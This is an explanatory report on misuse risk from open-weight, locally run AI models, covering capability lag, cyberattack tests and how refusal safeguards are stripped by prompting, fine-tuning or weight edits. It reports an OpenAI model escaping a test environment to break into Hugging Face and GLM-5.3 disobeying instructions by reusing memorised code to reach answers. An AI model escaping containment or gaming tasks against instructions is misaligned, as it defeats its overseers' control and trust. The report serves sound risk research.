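How much offline use changes the risk from abusive content depends on when the harm occurs. Making sexual images of a child does harm even if the person who made them never shares them, and being offline hides this completely. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing such material. Election lies and fake intimate images of adults do most of their damage once other people see them, so the person who made them has to go online, where a platform may catch them, though without help from a watermark or a provider's logs. Fraud that relies on conversation is harder to run offline. Saxe expects criminals to use open models to keep up long romance and investment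 scams with little human effort, but a disconnected model can't exchange messages with a victim unless someone copies each one across by hand, which removes most of the labour saving.

Running a model offline limits cyberattacks by agents more than it limits other harms. In the attacks that concern Saxe, an agent breaks into a network, makes sure it can stay there and spreads to other machines while its operator does something else. It can't do any of this without a connection to the target. It can still do much of the preparation, such as looking for flaws in a copy of the target's software, writing code to exploit them and testing that code on the same computer. A person can then carry the finished program to a connected machine, which may be easier than the preparation if the attack is well prepared.

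Being offline also cuts the attacker off from better models. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which researchers got an uncensored model to draft ransomware and then used stronger models with safeguards to make it work. To take that second step, an attacker would have to go online and show part of the work to a provider. But an attacker has little reason to stay offline during the attack itself. If the model runs on a private machine with an internet connection, the target's defenders may see the intrusion, but no provider sees the instructions behind it. Saxe fears this set-up, in which the model is local but not offline.

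Users have an interest in containing a model that acts against them, such as a faulty agent that deletes files or a model that someone has sabotaged. Sokhansanj warns that attackers can replace legitimate models on download sites with malicious ones. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many hands, any of which could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. An offline model can't send the user's documents to anyone, receive outside commands or copy itself to another computer. Physical disconnection is also a stronger barrier than containment software. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, and it could not have reached Hugging Face from a computer with no network connection.

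Even offline, a sabotaged model can damage the files it works on, or write a program with a hidden flaw that the user later installs on a connected server. Bad medical advice is as harmful offline as online. If other users discover a fault in the model, the owner of a machine that never connects won't receive a warning or an automatic repair. Owners may also introduce faults themselves, since Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. When the copy is private, nobody else can notice the change.

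Many set-ups that people call offline are still connected to other systems. A company may block a model from the internet but leave it on an internal network with its email, payroll and customer records. That keeps outsiders away and makes it harder for data to leave, but a faulty agent could still damage everything on the network. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions. For an honest user, strict permissions on a connected machine may give better protection than disconnecting a machine where the agent can change anything.

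### Does private hardware limit the scale of harm?

A provider can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while someone at home may manage one. This suggests that local misuse will stay small in scale, even if it is hard to detect. Tse and colleagues make a version of this argument for the largest open models. Running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill that, in their view, the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

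How much this matters depends on how much work each harm requires. Suppose a home computer produces 50 tokens a second around the clock, or 4.32 million a day. This rate and the token counts below are invented.

| Task | Tokens for each attempt | One machine | 100 rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fraudulent email | 500 | 8,640 a day | 864,000 a day |
| Search a large program for flaws | 10 million | One every 2.3 days | 43 a day |
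| Answer a set of questions about a pathogen | 50,000 | 86 a day | 8,640 a day |

One machine is enough for a serious email fraud, and someone who wants to learn about a pathogen may need only a few good answers, so limited hardware does little to prevent either harm. It does slow down a search for software flaws, because an agent may need many long attempts before one succeeds.

The limit is also loosening. Saxe expects compressed versions of GLM-5.2 to need less equipment than the original. The blogger jyn argues that an ordinary person's savings would buy a machine that runs GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's later model, quickly and around the clock. But price isn't the only obstacle. A reader who replied to Saxe was surprised that attackers hadn't made more use of DeepSeek's v4 models, and suggested that large models were still hard to set up and that companies hosting them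 might be watching. This is a guess, but it fits Tse and colleagues' view that skill matters as well as hardware.

Renting machines weakens the scale argument most, because the user in the table can pay to go from one machine to 100 and return them when the work is done. The user still controls the filters and the logs, but a cloud company is involved again. It has the user's payment details and can shut off the machines if it learns what they are being used for.

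Saxe also expects a black market in which criminals run open models without safeguards and sell others access to them, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Buyers would need neither hardware nor skill, so the limits of private equipment would no longer restrict them. They would again be sending their requests to a host, though. The criminals running it would have no interest in stopping buyers, but the police could obtain any records they kept.

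## How capable locally run models are, and how fast that changes

The uses of a private machine depend first on which models fit on it. Models small enough for a home computer are weaker than the best hosted ones, but in 2024 and 2025 they usually matched a given hosted model within about a year. Larger open models, which need a server or an expensive desktop, took a few months. A model can also get stronger after its developer publishes the weights, so release-day tests may understate what it will eventually be able to do.

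### What fits on which machine

A model with 20 billion weights at four bits each needs 10 gigabytes under the memory rule (weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8). The machines in the table have some memory left for the text the model is working on.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Bits per weight | Gigabytes for weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, smaller version | 21 | 4 | about 10 | Laptop or graphics card with 16 GB |
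| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 4 | 15 | Gaming card with 24 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 | 4 | 160 | Two Nvidia H200 server processors, or a desktop with at least 192 GB that its graphics processor can use |
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 753 | 4 | 377 | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 753 | 8 | 753 | Two such Macs, or a server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 4 | 1,400 | More than eight H200s |

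The machine must also read memory quickly, because generating each token requires reading every weight used for it. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which comes to 20 gigabytes at four bits per weight. A desktop that reads 800 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most 40 tokens a second. If the model used all its weights for each token, the limit would be about two tokens a second.

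Compressing GLM-5.2 to eight bits seems to reduce its performance only slightly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the eight-bit version, which Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and ran it on rented Nvidia processors. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this version reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests. Anyone with a suitable server can therefore run much the same model that Z.ai sells. CAISI didn't test a four-bit version, which would fit on a single desktop but might perform worse.

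### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a home computer with one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500.

Epoch's data include scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and by December Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 15 billion weights, scored 57.5%. That same month OpenAI's o1 raised the best score to 75%. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

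According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the lag was about seven months on that test but 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in ordinary use than on most of its tests.

Epoch AI's estimate is now more than a year old, and *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject, contains no newer one for consumer hardware. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released a year after the estimate, would be an obvious model to use in an update. Meta found that compression did Glimmer little harm, but it compared the compressed model only with the uncompressed version, so we can't tell from that finding how far Glimmer trails the best hosted models.

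### The best open models of any size

Researchers usually estimate the capability gap between open and closed models by scoring an open model on some tests, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two. Their methods differ mainly in the tests they use.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cybersecurity skills in two ways for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also asked models to attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

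Epoch combines many tests into a single index and has a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the cybersecurity index to assess GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR.

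| Estimate | Basis | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests combined | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | All tests combined | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
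| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI earlier measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks for models released between January and September 2025, so its estimate has since shrunk. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

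### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is that a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and further behind in another. On Artificial Analysis' general index, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points when it came out, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 in Z.ai's own tests, against 78 for Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder suggested that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was also weak at such tasks. This is plausible because a model that learns from another model's answers may pick up little about hacking if the other model refuses to discuss it. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so open models don't always lag most in that area.

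The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on questions that resemble those in a public test, or on the test questions themselves.

CAISI's results fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On CAISI's own private benchmark, PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and check that it still works, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Secrecy may not be the only reason the gaps differ, because both models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which left little room for a difference between them.

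Researchers also use different end dates when they measure how far open models lag behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Measured to 3 December, when Raschka did the calculation, the lag was 93 days. That figure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

A model can trail the leading model by two months and still rank near the top. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro behind only Claude Opus 5.5 when Moonshot first offered it through its API in October. Raschka's estimate is lower partly because it includes this model, which came out after all the cyber estimates in the table.

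A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if closed models have recently made a jump. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity, since it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. But Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview in April, and it scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open models would repeat that jump.

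When progress is steadier, Mozilla's figures can be used to convert a lag into a difference in ability. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take about seven hours.

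Mozilla also found that the figure for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed models in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because it extrapolates from short trends, and because open developers who learn from closed models may slow down as the gap narrows.

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing model may be larger. For misuse, the comparison with available models is usually more relevant, because an attacker can't use a model that its developer keeps for its own staff.

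### What the models managed in cyberattack tests

In July 2026, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, both in cybersecurity and overall, but well behind the strongest closed American models at cyber tasks. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

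CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. An attacker choosing between GLM-5.2 on a private server and GPT-5.5 through a normal account would therefore see a smaller difference than the one in CAISI's scores, and might get further with GLM-5.2, the weaker model.

The same month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

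In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network.

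Real networks are usually harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has a deliberately built attack route, no defenders responding to the attack, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test is therefore better evidence about neglected networks than about well-run ones. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

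CAISI's assessment of 17 September ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model, as Fasano and colleagues noted. In October the security research firm Irregular tested the published weights in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. It moved between machines, built new routes through the network and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

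GLM-5.3 may be less dangerous than those successes suggest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model failed to complete ten of the scenarios and still trails the leading closed models. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

In a separate test, Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered program with the memorized original, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Closed models do this too, so such tests are less trustworthy for both kinds of model, even without internet access.

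Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach the right answer. This makes it less trustworthy for honest users, who need an agent to follow their instructions. It doesn't reduce the concern about attackers, who may not care how the model gets a result.

There is less public evidence about biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The cyber results above can't show how much a local model would help someone develop a biological weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

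### The price of an attempt

A weaker model may still be useful to an attacker if it costs less, because the attacker can try more often. AISI estimated that one run in its simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens, would cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek.

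Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Seventy runs that all stop at the same step achieve no more than one run. In The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier at the time. However, on tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

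Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, and at a hypothetical price of $50 per attempt, each success would cost $500 on average. An attacker on a real network might not get ten attempts, because each failure could alert the defenders.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a fix reveals where the flaw is, but the result shows that an open model can already do more than solve artificial exercises.

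AISI based its figures on developers' advertised prices for hosted use. Someone running a model privately pays for hardware and electricity instead, and often waits longer. At 50 tokens a second, writing 100 million tokens would take 23 days. A real run would probably take less time, since much of the total is likely to be text that the model rereads, which is faster to process than writing new text.

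### How a published model can get stronger

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made from GLM-5.2's base model through post-training alone, shows how much ability can remain undeveloped in weights that are already public. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced its successor less than nine weeks later. Z.ai's model card gives these results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
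| CyberGym | Find and confirm flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits, within six hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Carry out long tasks on a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE | Solve software engineering problems | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions with the help of tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |

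These are the developer's own figures, but an outside test supports the most worrying change. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

The gains were largest on long practical tasks and smaller on expert questions. Post-training of this kind seems to improve how well a model uses its knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge. An early version that knows a lot but handles long tasks badly may therefore have the most room to improve.

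Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by reinforcement learning in simulated workspaces. In one, the model had to find out why a machine learning system had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix didn't make the results worse. Z.ai needed more of these workspaces than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to make them. Another agent graded the model's work. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

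Some of GLM-5.3's training rewarded it for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai intended the model to get better at this, but did not intend its much larger improvement at building exploits. A developer or an outsider could therefore make an open model more dangerous while trying to make it better at something else.

Z.ai hasn't said how much computing power this took, but we can estimate it roughly. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight in use, and learning from it takes about six more. With 40 billion weights in use, each token takes about 320 billion operations. If the training used a trillion tokens, an invented figure, it would need 3.2 × 10²³ operations. A server processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 220,000 hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost around $670,000, and perhaps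 several times more because processors stand idle while agents finish their tasks.

That is too much for most individuals but well within reach of a company or government. The workspaces and expertise may be harder to obtain than the processors. Z.ai already had a working training method and people who knew the model well. An outsider would have to build or copy the method and acquire the expertise. Most people who modify GLM-5.3 don't attempt anything like this. Its Hugging Face page lists 37 quantised versions, which make the model easier to run, and only three fine-tuned ones.

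Smaller improvements require no training. CAISI found that using Z.ai's recommended instructions for maths questions raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined user has the time and motive to make that effort.

CAISI's July test accurately measured GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it. But the model came with the permissive MIT licence, so anyone with enough money and skill could have started the same kind of training in June. A developer that publishes an early version because it is still weak also gives others a base to build on, possibly before learning how much the model can improve.

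## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

How much protection remains after a model's weights are released depends on the kind of safeguard. A local user can run the model without its filters and can retrain it to refuse less, just as they could retrain it to do more. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start has held up better in tests, but it is harder to do and works only for some dangers.

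### Filters and refusals

Anthropic runs filters around its hosted model Fable 5, and when they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected the model's results in independent tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, moving it from second place to 94th. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

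Customers of a hosted service can't remove a filter that interferes with ordinary science questions, but people who run published weights can, and even honest users have good reason to do so.

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge and skill in place, so someone can remove the refusals and still have a capable model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They write that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. CAISI, which found GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed, also says that users can get round even robust safeguards when they host an open model themselves.

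### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published measurements of the problem on 29 September 2026. Fasano and colleagues tested how well GLM-5.3 attacks software and how easily someone can get it to do so against its training. Vonk (2026) sets out the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. All the tests took place in isolated environments, against targets created only for testing.

GLM-5.3 made 410 attempts at the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, an average of ten per flaw, and built a complete exploit in 50 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public five months earlier, succeeded in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be chance.

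In the other benchmark, the models tried to take full control of programs from open-source projects in 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Success rates this low are weak evidence on their own, but two practical sessions support that interpretation.

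In one session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours of computing, with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices for hosted use.

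CAISI found a much wider gap on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to, because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The best American model may also have been newer than Mythos Preview. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, which is roughly what we would expect if it had caught up with a model from April.

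GLM-5.3 normally refuses a plain request to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways round this in a simulated setting, 50 times each.

| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | The same attack on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Only a prompt | 64% | Claude refused |
| Control of the software that runs the model | 92% | Not possible through the API |
| The weights | 100% | Not possible through the API |

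With 50 trials, the true rate behind the 64% could plausibly be from about 50% to 76%. Even at 50%, the safeguard would be poor, because an attacker whose request fails can try again.

Anthropic altered the weights of GLM-5.3, which cut the model's refusals of clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%. The altered model did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Few attackers would have to pay even that much, since other people put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

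Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and contrast it with Claude, on which none of these attacks worked. But only the prompt attack tests how well each company trained its model to refuse. The other two failed on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can access its weights or the software that runs it. If Anthropic published a Claude model's weights, there is no good reason to expect its refusals to last longer than those of Z.ai's model, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest they wouldn't.

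The comparison shows two separate weaknesses. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to resist misleading prompts better, as Anthropic did with Claude, but it could have done much less about the other attacks unless it kept the model on its own servers.

Anthropic has a stake in the debate. It doesn't publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Vonk points all this out and adds that Anthropic doesn't mention the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work before publishing the weights. But whatever refusals Z.ai added in that time could also be removed. Vonk usually argues for running models locally, yet accepts that, beyond a certain level of capability, the advantages of local use also help people who want to do harm. An advocate of local models has little reason to concede that unless the evidence is fairly strong.

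### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

If an attacker can remove refusals for a few thousand dollars, a developer learns little by testing how often its model refuses. Wallace and colleagues object on these grounds to earlier open releases, whose developers mostly tested the model as published. So they attacked gpt-oss themselves before its release, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

One biology test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored higher than the experts. Someone who had tested only the released version might have concluded that the model contained no useful information.

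Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They gave themselves the same means and worked on the larger gpt-oss model in three ways:

- **Refusals.** They trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment its general abilities stayed the same.
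- **Biology.** They added public and in-house biology questions, practice in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and training in how to search the web.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 hacking challenges, in an environment with standard security tools and a web browser, and blocked sites that gave away the answers.

They then compared the results with o3, OpenAI's own closed model, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by tricking it.

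| Test | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Below o3, about level with the other open models, above human experts |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |
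| Professional hacking challenges | Below o3, little better than before the training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, and the same for o3 |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the hacking tasks, the original gpt-oss had never refused, and browsing rarely helped. The model failed those tasks mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on good ideas too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general agent skills, and training on a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

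These results supported release because they put gpt-oss below OpenAI's High level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also gave more weight than in earlier releases to what people could already download. Without browsing, the released gpt-oss was at most slightly better than at least one existing open model on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

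That was a careful basis for the decision, and more than most open developers have published. But the company tested its own product with its own training methods, and it decided what counted as too dangerous.

### What worst-case testing can't cover

A worst-case test measures the worst that the testers managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their test may have fallen short of the true worst case. They had little specialist data and no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, though other researchers have got better results by splitting work among several agents. They also didn't put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data, as a patient attacker might.

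GLM-5.3 suggests that this kind of gap can be large. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June, using the methods Z.ai had then, might well have missed the skill at building exploits that the same base model showed in August.

An attacker can also make up for a weak model by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They think that many tries could be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter attackers trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

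The tests covered two kinds of danger, and only in the larger gpt-oss model. Testing the stronger of two similar models is a sensible shortcut, but the smaller one is the one that runs on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI left out a third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it judged the model to be far from capable of this. The study also left out fraud and abusive material, though producing them takes far less capability than making a biological weapon.

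*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive tests, it was unable to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

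Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to build that resistance into the weights. During training, they simulated attacks on the model, checked after each one whether the safeguard still worked, and adjusted the original weights so that it would survive better next time. They reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights.

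Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to an attack could defeat a safeguard that had looked strong in its developers' own tests, and warned that such tests can easily make people think a safeguard is more durable than it is.

Safeguards are hard to preserve after release partly because a developer can prepare a model only for attacks it has thought of, while attackers can keep trying new methods on their own copies and need only one that works. Tamper resistance could still be worthwhile if it raised the cost of removing safeguards from $1,200 to $100,000, because that would deter many amateurs. But the protection lasts only until somebody pays that cost and shares the altered weights.

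### Filtering the training data

Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This suggests removing dangerous material from the data before training starts, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models were still substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards,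 added after training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

This is the best result so far for a lasting safeguard, but the attack was small. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours and $26 at the processor speed and price assumed in the estimate for GLM-5.3's training. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least $1 million. An attacker would also need a good collection of the missing text, which may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Even so, the experiment doesn't show whether the safeguard would withstand a well-funded, patient attacker.

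The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering keeps a model from supplying the facts itself, but the model can still explain a document that the user has found elsewhere.

OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and also cut several biology datasets by about half, with discouraging results. To see whether the cut had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from, since textbooks and papers repeat the same facts many times. More reassuringly, Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the extra biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by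 adding it back.

Casper and colleagues conclude from these and other experiments that filtering can work but is sensitive to how the developer does it. Two of the people behind *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and Casper, are also the first two authors of that review, so it isn't an independent verdict on their method. They do set out its limits:

- Filtering seems to work for knowledge of a whole technical field, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens. It works poorly for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, and for some narrow scientific topics.
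- Nobody knows how well it can separate skills that overlap, such as attacking and defending computer systems.
- The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing that training needed, but it also threw out many harmless documents.
- Larger models may need stricter filtering, because they can learn more from each document that slips through.
- A developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

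Smaller early versions could help with the last of these problems. A developer can train a small model on the filtered data and check what it has learned before spending far more on the large one, although a good result wouldn't guarantee the same from the large model.

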